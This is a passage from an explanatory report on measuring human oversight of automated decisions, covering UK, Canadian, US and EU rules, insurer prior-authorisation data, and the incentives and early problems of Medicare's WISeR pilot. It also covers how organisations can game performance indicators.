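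- set performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and report them to management;
- record how often reviewers disagree with one another;
- test reviewers periodically without the system's help;
- insert simulated anomalies where this is safe, and record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond;
- audit a set share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes.

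A fixed percentage is a poor way to choose a sample size, because precision depends on the number of cases checked. Ten per cent of the invented agency's 10,000 monthly cases is 1,000, which is plenty. An office with 200 cases a month would check only 20, and if 6% of its decisions were wrong, it would find no errors in about three months out of ten.

In the UK, the ICO's guidance, which was not yet final in November 2026, treats human intervention on request as a legal duty ("must"). It treats recording each review and analysing the outcomes as recommendations ("should"), so counting how often reviewers change contested decisions is good practice but not a legal duty.

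The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many errors the checks catch.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to publish an assessment of each system's likely impact, monitor its outcomes on a schedule and publish information on its effectiveness. A person must make the final decision at the two highest of the four impact levels. The directive lets departments choose which figures demonstrate effectiveness, so a department could report faster processing and omit the errors its reviewers missed.

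American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, they must test the system before use, monitor it afterwards, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and senior officials can waive individual requirements. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish override or error rates.

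The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring platforms to publish the indicators themselves. Online platforms, except small ones, must report on their content moderation at least once a year, and the largest must do so twice. All of these platforms must give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, along with the number of user complaints, the median time taken to decide them, and the number of decisions reversed. The largest must also break accuracy down by official EU language, which can reveal that a tool works well in German but badly in Maltese.

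An error rate in such a report means little unless the platform explains how it identified the errors. If its software removes a million posts and 20,000 are restored after complaints, the platform could report an error rate of 2%, even if an audit of a random sample of removals would find 8%. Neither figure includes the harmful posts that the software left up.

### What American insurers had to publish

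A 2024 federal regulation requires certain American health insurers to publish figures on prior authorisation every year. The first set, covering 2025, was due by 31 March 2026. KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) found that insurers have to give only percentages, combined across all services and excluding prescription drugs, and don't have to give reasons for denials. It also found that locating the figures takes effort, because some insurers put everything for one type of plan together and others spread it over several web pages.

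The lack of a breakdown by service is a serious problem for patients. UnitedHealthcare reported that it approved 95% of requests in its Medicare Advantage plans. An insurer could reach the same figure by approving 98% of 90,000 requests for scans and 68% of 10,000 requests for rehabilitation. A patient who requested rehabilitation would have almost a one in three chance of denial but could not learn this from the published figure. Patients have the same problem with industry-wide ranges, such as the 12–18% of standard requests that insurers denied in 2025, according to 1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026).

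KFF also points out that a high approval rate raises the question of why the insurer requires approval at all. If an insurer approves 99% of requests for a service, the delays for patients and doctors may outweigh any savings from the checks. Judging this requires figures for each service.

Washington and Massachusetts already publish analyses by type of service and include prescription drugs, and KFF suggests them as models. A publication that let outsiders judge human review would need to go further. For each type of case, it should contain:

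- the number of cases at every stage, from recommendations and overrides to refusals, appeals and reversals;
- the main reasons for refusals and for reversals;
- the time from a person's first request to the final answer, and the age of the cases still open;
- the error rate from a random audit, for approvals as well as refusals, with the sample size and the rules for choosing cases;
- the same figures for different demographic groups;
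- the dates of changes to the system, the rules or the definitions.

The publisher should put all this in one file with a standard layout, so that researchers can combine data from different organisations and years without copying numbers from dozens of web pages. Small groups need some protection, because if only three people from a group applied for a benefit in one town, their neighbours might be able to work out who was refused. The agency can combine towns or years until the numbers are large enough.

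### How the WISeR pilot pays for denials

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, extended prior authorisation in traditional Medicare through a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS plans to run the pilot, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections for pain.

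CMS assigned one technology company to each state. These contractors can use AI to assess requests, but a clinician must review every denial. Doctors may treat a patient without prior authorisation, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what a contractor earns when it denies a request in advance:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

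The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in the area receives the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already denied on medical grounds in 2025, so that contractors don't get credit for savings that predate them. The quality multiplier is 100% if the contractor earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% if it earns 60–84%, and 90% if it earns less than 60%.

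For a service with a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 10%, the contractor earns nothing for an approval, but earns $450 for a denial if it has the top quality score and $405 if it has the worst.

CMS argues that other parts of the design discourage wrongful denials. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor gets no payment, or has to return it, if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the contractor bears the cost of each review but can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS also audits decisions, and the results affect the quality score. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that contractors "will be financially penalized for inappropriate denials" and that CMS may remove those with a high rate of inaccuracy.

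The quality score imposes only a weak financial penalty for wrongful denials. Suppose a contractor with a top score is paid for 10,000 denials. If it then adds wrongful denials that nobody reverses, and its score falls to the lowest band, which pays 90%, it needs only about 1,111 of them to earn as much as before (11,111 × 90% ≈ 10,000). Any more would increase its income. This calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing requests and the risk of losing the contract, which probably deters contractors more than the multiplier does.

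Contractors lose their payment after a successful appeal, but this penalty also misses some wrongful denials. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a doctor can appeal only after providing the service and submitting a claim, so the doctor has to treat the patient knowing that Medicare will refuse the claim at first and may never pay it. If the doctor gives up and the patient goes without treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and the contractor keeps its payment. The appeal figures therefore miss the patients harmed most by wrongful denials, those who go without treatment.

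The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, considered these incentives in a May 2026 legal decision, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026). It found that CMS had in effect transferred authority to decide these claims from Medicare's regular contractors to the technology companies. Medicare pays the regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. Because the new review method and pay could change the outcome of claims, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the pilot to Congress before it took effect.

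The health department had replied that the notice was only guidance, and GAO rejected that argument. The department also said the pilot didn't change what Medicare covers. GAO found that this didn't settle the matter, since a new decision-maker can reach different results under the same rules. But GAO didn't find that contractors were wrongly denying care. It said the pilot's eventual effect on coverage decisions was unclear, and it acknowledged that requiring a clinician's review is a safeguard.

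### What the released records show

Much of what the public knows about the pilot's first months comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS and began publishing in 2026. Two contractors alone denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more requests than it approved.

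CMS had noticed problems early. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, an article for Newsweek, describes letters that it sent to four of the six contractors between January and March:

| Contractor | What CMS wrote | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
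| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline | None in the released records |

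*CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Parker Poe, reports that CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment, and later required a plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions. CMS was therefore monitoring its contractors and acting on what it found, at least on delays.

The delays affected patients. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, which Hanson also cites, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent 10 hours on the road for one spinal injection because he learned only on the first trip that he needed approval. One Washington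 patient needed more than two months to overturn an incorrect denial, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, published in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

The 72-hour limit doesn't cover a patient's whole wait. The limit applies to the contractor, so if a doctor sends the request through one of Medicare's regular contractors, the time taken to forward it doesn't count. The 72 hours also restart with every resubmission. If the contractor denies a request on day 3, the doctor resubmits it on day 10, and the contractor approves it on day 13, both decisions are on time, but the patient has waited 13 days.

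The 20,000 denials are harder to interpret. CMS chose these services because it suspected that doctors overuse them, so a careful reviewer might also deny many requests. Comparing Washington with Ohio doesn't solve the problem. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. If it did, Ohio's early approval rate doesn't reflect how many requests deserved approval.

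An error rate from a random audit is missing. EFF's list of the released records includes the guide to how CMS audits contractors, along with reports on the number of requests and the speed of decisions, but no audit results. Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that Democrats in Congress also pressed CMS for more data in June 2026.

The audit wouldn't have to be large. If independent clinicians re-examined a random 400 of 20,000 denials and found 40 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take 3 percentage points. That would mean about 1,400 to 2,600 wrongful denials in total. The clinicians should also re-examine some approvals, since a contractor could avoid wrongful denials by approving everything.

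Congress has not settled the pilot's future. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering its repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The pilot has kept running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

### How to improve a figure without improving decisions

Nothing in the released records establishes that WISeR's contractors manipulated their figures. But anyone whose pay, promotion or reputation depends on an indicator has a reason to improve the number by the easiest available route. The usual defence is to pair each target with another indicator that gets worse, or fails to improve, when people take the easy route. Using the invented agency's figures:

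| Target | Easy route | What the target shows | What the paired indicator shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override at least 8% of recommendations | Pick extra cases to override at random | Override rate rises from 5% to 8% | Share of overrides that were right falls from 80% to 52% |
| Decide claims within three days | Do the simple claims first | 100% of decided claims are on time | 80% of all claims received are on time |
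| Keep the overturn rate low | Concede strong appeals before a ruling | Overturn rate falls from 76% to 40% | Share of refusals reversed, including concessions, stays at 5.5% |
| Reduce the number of appeals | Make appealing harder | Appeal rate falls from 7.2% to 3.6% | Share of wrong refusals corrected on appeal falls from 50% to 25% |

An agency that sets an override quota because it worries about passive reviewers can end up with more errors. To raise the override rate from 5% to 8%, the reviewers need 300 more overrides a month. If they pick them at random from the 9,500 cases they would have accepted, they will correct about 19 errors and introduce 281, and the month's total will be 962 errors instead of 700. A ceiling on overrides leads reviewers to let errors through to stay below it, which the agency can detect by auditing a random sample of accepted recommendations.

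Doing simple cases first is sensible because it gets many people a quick answer, but it becomes a problem when nobody returns to the hard ones. In the table, reviewers receive 1,000 claims, decide the 800 simple ones within three days and leave the other 200. A report that covers only decided claims would show all of them as on time. Similarly, a report that covered only delivered decisions would omit New Jersey's 459 undelivered ones, although there is no evidence that Genzeon was putting off difficult cases. Managers should also see the age of the oldest open cases, sorted by difficulty.

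Quiet settlements are harder to judge. Suppose the agency expects to lose 190 of its 250 appeals and concedes 150 of them early. The appeal body then rules on the other 100 and overturns 40. The 150 people get their money sooner, but if the appeal body never rules on the agency's misreading of a rule, the agency can keep refusing everyone else the rule applies to. The agency should count each concession as a reversal and report how many other refusals it reopened for the same reason.

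An agency can make appeals harder by shortening the deadline, lengthening the form or demanding documents the claimant has already sent. The paired indicator in the table depends on an audit of refusals that nobody appealed, but the agency can get an earlier warning by counting the people who start an appeal and don't finish it.

Organisations can also improve a figure by changing what counts as a case. WISeR contractors can "dismiss" a request that falls outside the pilot, duplicates another or lacks essential information, without considering whether the patient needs the treatment. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, its page for doctors, states that "a dismissal is not a denial". That is correct under the rules, and contractors earn nothing from dismissals. But a contractor that approves 600 of 1,000 requests, denies 250 and dismisses 150 could report a denial rate of 25%, although 40% of requests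 ended without approval. The paired indicator is the share of all requests approved within, say, 30 days, including any that the doctor corrects and resubmits.

An indicator can also get worse for a harmless reason. WISeR lets contractors exempt doctors who submit at least 10 requests and win approval for at least 90% of them. Suppose half of the requests come from doctors with a 95% approval rate and half from doctors with a 65% rate. The overall denial rate is 20%. Once the first group is exempt, the denial rate rises to 35%, even though the contractor treats the remaining requests as before. A comparison of denial rates before and after the exemptions should therefore leave the exempt doctors out of both periods.

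The exemption also gives contractors a reason to deny requests, since they can't earn anything from a doctor who becomes exempt. For a doctor with 10 requests, two denials are enough to prevent an exemption. CMS could check for this by auditing whether denials are wrong more often for doctors just below the 90% threshold than for other doctors.

Rewarding accuracy is better than rewarding denials, but the size of the penalty matters. Suppose CMS audited a random 5% of denials and fined the contractor for each wrongful one it found. A wrongful denial that earned the contractor $450 would have a one in 20 chance of being caught, so the fine would have to be at least $9,000 to remove the profit. CMS could get the same result by using the sample to estimate the total number of wrongful denials and withholding payment for all of them. It would have to draw the sample itself, so that the contractor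 couldn't choose which files the auditors saw. It would also have to penalise wrongful approvals, because otherwise the contractor's safest strategy would be to approve everything.
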